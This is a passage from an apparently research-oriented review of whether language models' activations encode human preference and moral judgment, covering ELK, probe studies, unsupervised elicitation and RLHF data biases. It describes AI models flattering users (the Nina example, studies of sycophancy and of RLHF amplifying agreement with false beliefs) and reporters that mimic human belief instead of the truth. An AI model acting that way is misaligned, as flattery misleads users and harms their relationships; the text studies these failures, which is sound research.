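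Some natural fixes have not solved that problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could meet this condition by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

The human simulator may be especially easy to learn in a language model. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse whatever model of people the predictor already has. A base model is trained entirely to predict what people write, whereas a camera predictor needs a model of people only when they affect the scene.

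### When the rater's opinion is the right answer

A person can be wrong about whether the diamond is safe, but people's own opinions determine what they prefer, as with Ana's taste in recipes. A model that predicts those opinions has therefore found preference itself, and the human simulator is the correct reporter. This is a good reply to the proxy view as long as "preference" means the choices that raters make.

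The salient concept and preference differ again when preference means what people would want if informed. Suppose Nina told a friend she was ill, went to a concert instead, and asks an assistant whether that was so bad. Reply A tells her she was right to put her own needs first. Reply B says the lie will probably hurt her friend and suggests how to apologise. The table shows which reply ranks higher under each of several concepts.

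| Concept | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nina's rating straight after reading | A |
| Warm and approving tone | A |
| What most people would say about her behaviour | B |
| Nina's rating if she knew how each reply would affect the friendship | Probably B |

Conventional opinion is a better guide than Nina's approval here, but it is also a proxy. A century ago, following it would often have meant advising a woman to stay with a violent husband.

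Good evidence supports the first row. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up either to flatter them or not to. The people who talked to the flattering model rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality on average. They also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in an experiment where another 804 people read about invented users who were in the wrong by human consensus.

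The last row is still a guess, because participants rated the replies without learning how the replies had affected them. Asking them again later might not settle the question, because the flattering replies changed how people saw the conflict itself. Nina might lose her friend, blame the friend for it, and still approve of reply A.

Predicting an informed preference would take both kinds of reporter. A direct translator would supply the facts, such as how the friend is likely to react, and a human simulator would predict what Nina would think if she knew them. So simulating a person is harmful only when that person lacks facts that matter.

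Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might extend to questions that nobody can yet evaluate. A person picks the possible future self whose judgment they would trust most, that future self picks another, and so on, with an AI predicting each choice. They acknowledge that errors could accumulate, and that a cleverly designed advertisement could leave a future self with strange values. They tentatively suggest comparing many futures that look equally good in advance and distrusting a conclusion that appears in only one of them. By that standard, Nina's approval of her lie would count for little if she would have regretted the lie after reading almost any reply other than A.

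### Tests with a more salient rival

Canavan and colleagues tested elicitation against a more salient rival concept in several experiments, including the PolitiFact experiment described earlier. Their unsupervised methods included prompting a base model, with or without bootstrapping, and probes such as CCS. The probes that learned from labels on an easier task were trained to judge which of two numbers is larger.

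In the main experiments, the researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model about one property while another also varied in the data. For GSM8K, they gave the model a mathematics question with a correct and an incorrect solution, and had it judge a claim about which was more correct. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In other versions, they altered the punctuation or tense of one solution. The PolitiFact statements come from a dataset called LIAR. The researchers also used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites.

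| Dataset | What the prompt asked | Rival property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | A professor's endorsement | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | Altered punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | Altered tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Whether a statement is factually correct | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes agreed better with leaning |
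| Civil Comments | Whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping agreed with toxicity about as well or better |

PCA here stands for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. An ensemble combines the scores of many probes.

The GSM8K results fit the proxy view, since the most damaging addition was somebody's opinion. But the comparison with punctuation is not quite fair, because outside this experiment a professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is good evidence about a mathematics problem. A model with a good concept of correctness might still favour the professor's answer when its own is uncertain. The same objection applies to Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice's opinions. It is weaker for LIAR, because a statement's politics is poor evidence of its accuracy. The more likely explanation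 for the LIAR results is that a small model often lacks the information to check a politician's statistic, in which case almost any other property of the statement could dominate its answer.

The experiment that mixed mathematics with political value judgments, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, used the 70-billion-parameter model. To see whether a method was more confident about the mathematics, Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance in truth scores that comes from variation within the mathematics:

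relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the GSM8K scores, P for the political scores, and each μ for an average. Suppose half the GSM8K scores are 3 and half are −3. If the political scores are split the same way, relative confidence is 50 per cent. If half the political scores are 0.5 and half are −0.5, it is 97 per cent.

No method without correct labels for the task reached 60 per cent, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Some of the low values have an uninteresting cause. CCS, for example, had partly learned to separate mathematics from politics, which lowers the measure through its last term. Bootstrapping failed in a more worrying way. Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that it ended up labelling all the politically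 liberal answers as correct. If preference pairs without a right answer behave similarly, a method might label them confidently from one political or cultural viewpoint, and the coherence of the labels would not reveal this.

A third difficulty is that the cases that matter may be rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, the methods that learned from them never exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. These methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, which the researchers attribute partly to other salient features such as length. On GSM8K, training CCS and PCA probes only on correct solutions made them much worse, but training them only on incorrect solutions did no harm. The researchers found this surprising, since CCS normalises activations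 in a way that should remove the truth signal in both cases.

None of these datasets contains preference pairs, so the results show how elicitation can fail, but not how often it fails for preference. Canavan and colleagues also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and they used bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM. They made the tests easier by using correct labels, which would be unavailable in a truly unsupervised setting, to choose which layer to probe and which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

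### Whether a precise prompt or a few labels would help

A defender of elicitation could reply that a rival concept is a problem only when the request is vague. On this view, the model should use the right concept if the prompt specifies it exactly or a few labels rule out the others.

The LIAR results are hard to reconcile with the part about prompts. The model was given the claim that the statement was "factually correct" and asked whether this was true or false, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Prompts clearly have some influence, since Mahbub and colleagues elicited the opinions of different countries with only a few words. But they used a 70-billion-parameter model, and opinions are presumably the easiest thing for a model to represent about a country. A prompt seems able to select a concept that is already fairly salient, but less dependably when a rival concept is much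 more salient. Nobody has yet repeated the LIAR test on a much larger model, which might do better.

Canavan and colleagues tested the part about labels with their probes for comparing numbers. On the malware task, where these probes had the advantage of not depending on the unbalanced training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The probes still picked up political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. This is not surprising, because a comparison of two numbers has no political content, so a direction that mixes truth with political leaning can fit the labels as well as one that tracks truth alone.

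They also tried combining up to 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, in the hope that some would represent the right concept. One version weights each probe by how well it does on the number comparisons. Another uses consensus, reversing any probe that disagrees with the rest on more than half of the examples. Consensus helps if the probes make unrelated mistakes, but if most of them partly detect politics, it will reinforce that tendency. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, while bootstrapping did the opposite. A user without labels would not know which method to trust.

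Labels from the task itself should help more if they cover cases where the concepts favour different replies. If flattery and informed preference favour the same reply in nine pairs out of ten, only about two of 20 randomly chosen labels will distinguish them. Twenty labels for pairs chosen because the flattering reply is worse would be far more useful, but raters are most likely to make mistakes on these pairs. Nina would label her pair the wrong way round, and her label would count as evidence for the proxy. So a few labels could select the right concept, but only if they came from people who know more about the consequences than ordinary raters do.

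### Length and flattery in preference data

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly existing ratings favour the proxies. Length is the best-known candidate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 replies in the PRISM dataset, whose participants had first said how much they valued seven qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Length was not one of the seven, but of the twelve text features measured, it had the strongest association with ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.69 points for a reply one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt.

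Length may be part of what people want. At least 24 per cent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed reply at some point, and those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their ratings. People also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, though they may have been wrong. But length leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained, since all twelve features, the model that wrote the reply and the reply's position on the screen together explained only about a quarter of the variation for the same prompt.

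Controlling for length does not remove every superficial cue. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a benchmark of preferences between descriptions of emotions. A rule based only on how often each system's descriptions had won before agreed with the human label on 66 per cent of pairs, and it did as well as trained judges on pairs of matched length. The judges' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they had learned anything more than style, although the result doesn't prove that they had learned only style, because some systems may write better descriptions.

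The evidence on flattery is weaker than is commonly believed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly replies agreed with users' claims. The table shows how the preferred reply compared with the rejected one, as a percentage of pairs. The last row, calculated from the others, is the accuracy of predicting that the more agreeable reply is preferred and guessing at random when the two are equal.

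| Preferred reply was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Less agreeable | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Accuracy of predicting from agreement alone | 55.3 | 54.3 | 50.7 |

A concept of agreement alone would therefore predict raters' choices only a little better than chance. Much of the preference for agreement is also appropriate, because it occurs when the user is right. The most troubling figure is for invalid moral claims, such as a poor excuse for treating somebody badly. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, the share of these cases in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment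 it was slightly reversed. Raters' preference for politeness also varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in one large group of public comparisons did not seem to favour polite replies, although raters in the other datasets did.

A weak bias in the ratings can still have a large effect once developers train a model against them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show this with the standard formula for the result of such training:

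new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reply's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. Training will raise that rate to 54 per cent with β at 1, and to 76 per cent with β at 2.

Whether agreeing replies score higher on average depends on how strongly raters feel, as well as on how often they prefer agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Imagine ten agreeing replies, each compared with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 55 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.2). The tenth is so fawning that they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time (log-odds of −4.6).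 The average is about −0.3, so the agreeing replies have a lower average reward than the correction, even though raters favour nine of the ten over it.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, the same procedure made corrections more common.

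Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may share the user's mistaken belief and so prefer the agreeing reply because it looks correct to them, rather than because it is flattering. They expect this to be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

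## How well preference can be read from a model's activations

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between replies, probes predict the rater's choice only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Truth probes on simple statements come close to 100. The low figure could mean that models represent preference only faintly, or that people disagree so often about these replies that no probe could do much better. To choose between these explanations, we need to know who labelled the data, how consistently they did it, and which published accuracies are sound, because several of the highest don't measure human preference.

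### Base and post-trained models compared

Galatolo and Beloucif give the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models. They ran three small models on pairs of replies from three datasets and trained linear probes on 500 labelled pairs to tell chosen replies from rejected ones. The probe scores each reply separately and predicts that the one with the higher score was chosen. The table shows the percentage of new pairs for which this prediction matched the label.

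| Model | Version | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 58.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Post-trained | 57.7 | 62.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Post-trained | 61.0 | 62.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Base | 57.7 | 62.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Post-trained | 59.4 | 60.0 | 76.3 |

The choice of dataset affects the probes' results far more than post-training does. No base model differs from its post-trained version by more than 2.1 points, and each figure has an error range of about 2 to 4 points. So whatever these probes detect was already present after pretraining.

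The models may have seen the datasets, including the labels, during pretraining. To test this, Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar came out. The probe reached 78.3 per cent on Nectar, about the same as probes on the newer models, so memorised labels can't explain the result.

### Why an effect size of 3 can go with 60 per cent accuracy

The same paper reports Cohen's d values of 2.63 to 3.75 for the separation between chosen and rejected replies, which seem far too large for these accuracies. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within a group. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

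Suppose that d described the replies' positions along one direction, and that each group formed a bell curve of the same width. The best way to classify a single reply would be to check which side of the midpoint it falls on, and the accuracy would be:

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. When d is 3, the accuracy is Φ(1.5), or about 93 per cent. An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a d of only about 0.5.

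Galatolo and Beloucif calculated d over the full activation space, not along one direction. They give no formula, but a natural choice is the distance between the two average points, divided by the typical standard deviation of a single activation. A distance in many dimensions combines the differences in all of them:

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₀₄₈²)

In a model with 2,048 activations per layer, a difference of 0.066 standard deviations in each one gives a d of 3. If the activations varied independently, a probe could combine these small differences and reach 93 per cent accuracy. But Ying and colleagues found that activations vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Most of the differences therefore carry the same information, and combining them adds little.

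Chance can also inflate a d calculated this way. If we split replies at random into two groups of n, the average value of d² is 2 × 2,048 / n. With 500 replies in each group, d is about 2.9 even though the groups differ only by chance.

Another test in the same paper is a better guide. It measures how much the activations for chosen and rejected replies differ as whole distributions, and compares the result with randomly shuffled labels. The difference was statistically significant in eight of nine combinations of model family and dataset, but it was small on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (below 0.009, compared with 0.033 to 0.079 on Nectar). These sizes fit the probes' accuracies much better than d does.

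### Who made the labels

People chose the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, but the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback come from AI, reportedly OpenAI's GPT-4. The highest accuracies in the table above therefore measure how well a model's activations predict another model's judgments.

GPT-4's judgments may resemble people's, since it was trained on human ratings, but they seem much easier for a language model to predict. Galatolo and Beloucif also asked instruction-tuned models directly which reply was better. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with 89.9 per cent of the labels in Nectar and 71.2 per cent in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2 per cent in HH-RLHF, where people made the choices. This suggests that Nectar's labels are not simply a cleaner record of what people prefer, because a model that matched them this well should then have done better than chance on HH-RLHF too.

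Length may contribute too. The chosen and rejected replies in Nectar often differ in length, and Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that training on pairs of similar length would help avoid a length bias.

On UltraFeedback, the probes were right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time, even though the labels don't come from a crowd of people with different tastes. An accuracy of about 60 per cent therefore doesn't by itself imply that people disagree. The probe may have had too few labels, or a linear probe may be too simple. On Nectar, the post-trained Gemma model agreed with the labels 85 per cent of the time when asked, while the probe on its activations agreed only 79.4 per cent of the time. The probe evidently missed some of the information the model could use.

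### How 95 per cent became 65

Kirin used many more labels, but a faulty test at first made preference look clearly represented in the model's activations. The first version, from earlier in 2026, reported that a small network trained on the activations picked the preferred reply in HH-RLHF 95.2 per cent of the time, and a linear probe 84.5 per cent. The November 2026 version withdraws both figures. With the same model and data, the corrected accuracies are 64.7 per cent for the network and 61.5 per cent for the probe.

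The network read two replies together and gave a positive score when it rated the first one higher. The order was random in training, but the preferred reply always came first in the test, so a network biased towards the first reply would look very accurate. When Kirin repeated this test, the network was 94.9 per cent accurate, but only 19.2 per cent accurate with the two replies swapped. It rated the first reply higher in both orders for three quarters of the pairs.

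The remedy is to score every pair in both orders and separate the effect of the replies from the effect of their order:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Here s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first, and s(r, c) is the score with the rejected reply first. Suppose these are 1.0 and 1.6. The original test would count the pair as correct because 1.0 is positive. But the content part is −0.3, which slightly favours the rejected reply, and the score is positive only because the order part adds 1.3. Using the content part alone, the network is right 64.7 per cent of the time. The first version included a check for order effects, which found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This couldn't reveal the problem, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation.

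The linear probe had a different fault. Its dataset contained two rows for each pair of replies. One was the difference between the two replies' activations, and the other was the same difference with the signs reversed and the opposite label. Kirin split the rows at random between training and testing, so many test rows were sign-reversed copies of training rows. A probe that has memorised a training row automatically gets its reversed copy right. Keeping both rows of a pair in the same set fixes this.

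This kind of leak can also make a probe look worse than it is. Another of Kirin's probes scored replies one at a time. For 74 per cent of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation before it but the opposite label. The probe was right only 21.75 per cent of the time, far below chance. The first version reported this as a discovery that preference exists only in the comparison between two replies and not in either one alone. With a clean split, the same probe did slightly better than chance.

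A second version corrected those errors but underestimated the accuracy. To save computation, it kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the last reply, and in long conversations truncation removed that reply. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and in another 34 the full texts were already identical. The probe gave both inputs the same score in all 649 pairs, and the test counted each tie as an error. Counting these ties as half right raises the accuracy from 56.5 to 60.6 per cent. The current version keeps the end of each conversation.

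### What the corrected figures show

The corrected probes detect more than length. Choosing the longer reply is right 51.8 per cent of the time on the same pairs. Adding the overall size of the activations to length raises this to 52.9 per cent, which is 8.6 points below the linear probe's accuracy.

Some of the signal is nonlinear. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately was right 64.9 per cent of the time, 3.3 percentage points more than the linear probe. About one of those points comes from compressing the activations first, which also helps a linear probe.

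Kirin also tested whether reading the two replies together works better than scoring each one separately, as it should if a reply's value depends on what it is compared with. A network that read them together reached 65.6 per cent, 0.7 points higher than separate scoring. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the main comparison was inconclusive, and two further comparisons found no advantage. For these data, scoring each reply separately, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, seems to lose little or nothing.

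These results are for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a post-trained model that passes each token through its layers four times. Kirin tested the base version only on the truncated conversations, where it scored 55.5 per cent and the post-trained version scored 56.5 per cent. Counting each of the 649 ties as half correct would add about four points to both scores. The small difference agrees with the comparison of base and post-trained models above.

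The probes may still understate what the model represents, because Kirin averaged the activations over the conversation as well as the final reply. When Galatolo and Beloucif included the prompt in their averages, they could no longer distinguish the clusters of chosen and rejected replies.

### Much higher figures on UltraFeedback

The leak from mirrored rows casts doubt on some of the highest accuracies in this literature. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, probed three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after further training with six preference-training algorithms. They call the starting models "base", but these are public assistants that were already post-trained. The table gives their probes' percentage accuracy on UltraFeedback for the starting models and after training with three of the algorithms.

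| Model | Before | After DPO | After GRPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4 | 80.3 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0 | 84.7 | 94.8 | 97.0 |

DPO, GRPO and KTO are methods for training a model to give preferred replies. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that post-trained models represent preference quite clearly, and that it can be read almost perfectly from models trained with KTO.

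But Galatolo and Beloucif found only 60 to 63 per cent on UltraFeedback, including for a post-trained Llama model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, compared with Galatolo and Beloucif's 500, which should help. Sinha and colleagues also gave the probe each difference between activations a second time with its sign reversed, as Kirin first did. They don't say whether they kept the two versions together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a leak between the sets could account for much of the gap.

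The probe's improvement after KTO may instead come from easier data. Sinha and colleagues took the pairs for each probe from the version of UltraFeedback used for that algorithm. The KTO version consists of separate requests and replies marked as good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same request, so the good and bad replies may be easier to tell apart. The models' behaviour also barely changed. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that an AI judge scored out of 10, the Llama model averaged 6.33 before KTO and 6.31 after it. After DPO its score rose slightly, to 6.45, while the probe's accuracy fell by four points. We can therefore infer little about how well a model behaves from how accurately a probe reads the labels.

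### How much room the noise leaves

Galatolo and Beloucif attribute their low accuracy on HH-RLHF to noise. They cite a reported agreement between annotators of about 63 per cent and conclude that a probe with about 60 per cent accuracy is close to the ceiling. But the ceiling can be higher than the rate at which two raters agree, because both raters can make arbitrary choices, whereas a predictor could always give the majority's answer.

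To see how far apart the two can be, let p be the share of all raters who prefer the more popular reply in a pair, so p is between 0.5 and 1. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the popular reply or both pick the other one. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice matches a single rater with probability p. The formulas are simpler if we write m for the majority's lead, 2p − 1, which is between 0 and 1:

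agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²) / 2

ceiling = p = (1 + m) / 2

If agreement over the whole dataset is 0.63, the average of m² must be 0.26. The ceiling depends on the average of m, which the agreement rate doesn't determine, but which has two limits:

1. Since m is between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m. The average of m is therefore at least 0.26, and the ceiling is at least 1.26 / 2, or 63 per cent.
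2. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The average of m is therefore at most √0.26, or 0.51, and the ceiling is at most 1.51 / 2, or 75.5 per cent.

The lower limit applies if raters are unanimous on 26 per cent of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The upper limit applies if every pair is equally noisy, with 75.5 per cent of raters on one side. The same accuracy would mean very different things in these two cases:

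| Probe's accuracy on single labels | If 26% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips | If every pair is equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | Right on 81% of the unanimous pairs | Matches the majority on 66% of pairs |
| 61.5% | Right on 94% of the unanimous pairs | Matches the majority on 73% of pairs |
| 64.9% | Impossible | Matches the majority on 79% of pairs |

If the middle column is right, a linear probe's 61.5 per cent accuracy is close to the highest possible. If the right-hand column is right, the probe's choice differs from the majority's on more than a quarter of the pairs. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some requests have an obviously better reply and others don't.

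Kirin's nonlinear network reached an accuracy of 64.9 per cent, with a confidence interval from 63.8 to 65.9. This makes the lowest estimate of the ceiling unlikely. If the reported agreement is accurate, the ceiling must be at least slightly above 63. The network also did better than the linear probe on the same pairs, so the linear probe had not reached the ceiling. On these assumptions, the linear probe falls about 3 to 14 points short of the ceiling, and the nonlinear network falls between 0 and about 11 points short.

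The upper limit is less secure than the lower one because the calculation assumes that the two raters are interchangeable, and Galatolo and Beloucif don't say who the raters were. If the 63 per cent is how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers at Anthropic, the crowdworkers might agree perfectly among themselves and differ from the researchers on the other 37 per cent of pairs. A predictor of the crowdworkers' choices could then be 100 per cent accurate. The lower limit of 63 per cent would still hold, because a predictor could match the crowdworkers that often by giving the researchers' answers.

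The true ceiling may be well above 65 per cent. Kirin's first version quoted accuracies of 72 to 75 per cent for reward models, though only in a comparison that Kirin later withdrew. If the figures are right, a model fully trained on ratings is roughly ten points more accurate than a linear probe. Some of that gap could come from what the reward model learned about the raters rather than from anything the original model represented.

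Label noise can therefore explain much of the gap between 60 and 100 per cent, but not all of it. For HH-RLHF, the evidence is compatible with anything from a moderately good concept of what most people prefer to an excellent one that can't be tested on most pairs.

### Asking the model to judge

In the studies described so far, the model only reads a reply, and researchers probe its activations for signs of the reply's quality. Other researchers ask the model to compare two replies and probe its activations as it does so. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 50 models and eight sets of comparisons that they class as human-labelled. Their list of models doesn't mark which are base models, but it includes many post-trained ones, such as reasoning models and models built for judging.

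The table shows average accuracies in per cent. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the replies. "Stated verdict" is the model's own answer, averaged over both orders of the replies.

| Dataset | Length alone | Stated verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
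| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probes are most accurate where length predicts which reply is better. LLMBar's adversarial pairs, for example, are designed so that the worse reply looks better on the surface, and choosing the shorter reply is right 79.9 per cent of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 68.6 per cent, still well above the 50.7 per cent they got with shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about which reply is better that is missing from the models' verdicts, but much of the probe's original accuracy came from length.

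On HH-RLHF, where response length doesn't help predict which response raters preferred, the models' stated verdicts were slightly more accurate than the probe. This suggests that the models have little hidden knowledge of these raters' choices. Averaging over both orders of the responses raised the verdicts' accuracy from 55.1 to 58.2 per cent, so some of what looks like ignorance of human preference is a tendency to choose by position. This partly explains why Qwen 3 14B was at chance on the same dataset.

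Length bias doesn't seem to be the only reason the verdicts differ from human preference. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in the models' activations and removed it. This eliminated the bias, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before.

MT-Bench illustrates the difference between agreement and the noise ceiling. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that human raters agree on 64.6 per cent of its pairs, while their probe was right on 75.6 per cent. The two figures are compatible because the formulas above put the ceiling for that level of agreement between 64.6 and 77 per cent.

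Preference can't always be read from a model's activations. In another test, models scored single answers in Indian languages against a list of criteria, and people had scored the same answers. The correlation with the human scores was about zero for the models' stated scores and only 0.017 for the probes. The dataset had 80 answers, which gives a probe little to learn from, so the weak result may reflect the size of the dataset more than the models.

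### The same direction for quality and common sense

Probes score higher when the labels are cleaner. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used MT-Bench, but took the majority vote of a panel as the correct answer. Their probes scored about 0.8 on F1, a measure close to accuracy when both answers are about equally common. They reported the panel's agreement as 80 per cent, much higher than the 64.6 per cent in the other paper, probably because one figure counts ties as disagreements and the other leaves them out. The noise ceiling can therefore depend heavily on how ties are counted. The better reply is also probably easier to recognise in MT-Bench than in HH-RLHF, because MT-Bench compares replies from different chatbots.

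Maiya and colleagues studied only post-trained models. Their method uses normalised contrast pairs, as CCS does. They show the model two texts and add a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", then do the same with a version that ends in "2". A supervised probe learns from labelled differences between the activations for the two versions, while an unsupervised probe uses the direction along which the differences vary most.

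The unsupervised probes came close to the supervised ones on MT-Bench, so the judgment is salient as well as readable in these prompts. But the direction they find is not specific to preference. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, each with one of six datasets, and tested each probe on the other five. Three datasets contain people's ratings of writing, and three test common sense. For each dataset, the table gives the F1 scores of the probes trained on the other five.

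| Test dataset | What the model compares | Unsupervised probes | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | News summaries | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
| HANNA | Short stories | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
| ROCStories | Endings that fit a story or don't | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO | Statements about time | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS | Causes and the order of events | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

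Most unsupervised probes point in nearly the same direction whichever dataset they come from, though some have the opposite sign. They seem to detect whether the choice named at the end of the prompt is the one the model represents as correct, by whatever standard the prompt sets, such as coherence.

The supervised probes support this reading. On all three sets of writing, probes trained on story endings or on statements about time did best, scoring 0.71 to 0.78. Probes trained on other ratings of writing scored 0.62 to 0.67. If the model had a separate direction for good writing, probes trained on ratings of summaries should have predicted ratings of stories better than probes trained on a test of common sense did. Training on ratings seems instead to have biased the probes towards the habits of particular raters or the features of particular texts.

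The same direction therefore predicts judgments of quality fairly well and some judgments of common sense almost perfectly. The difference could be because the people who rated the writing disagreed with each other, or because the model represents quality less well. But the direction scored only 0.78 on CaTeRS, hardly better than on the news summaries, even though its questions about causes and the order of events should have more definite answers. So a score in the high 0.70s doesn't show that a question is a matter of taste.

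## Whether moral judgment is represented more crisply than preference

On Alpaca's pairs of replies, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ICM's labels matched the majority of raters 68 per cent of the time. On everyday moral questions, ICM matched people's labels 96 per cent of the time with a model a tenth of that size. The moral dataset excludes cases on which raters disagreed, so the gap between the two figures may not mean that base models represent right and wrong almost as sharply as facts, and only preference less clearly.

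### Moral labels from base models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applied ICM to four base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. The first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When asked directly, the smaller Llama model did little better than chance and the larger one got about 75 per cent right. ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model, and more accurate than the answers of the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat models' prompts contained many labelled examples. A reward model trained on 4,000 ICM labels was 71 to 75 per cent accurate on new items, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

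The second test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by type of moral reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for asking the base model directly and then for ICM. A dash means the paper gives the result only in a chart.

| ETHICS task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | – | 67 → 96 |
| Duty and justice | about 58 → 80 | under 80 → 94 | – |
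| Utilitarian comparisons | 52 → 60 | 76 → 82 | 49 → 60 |

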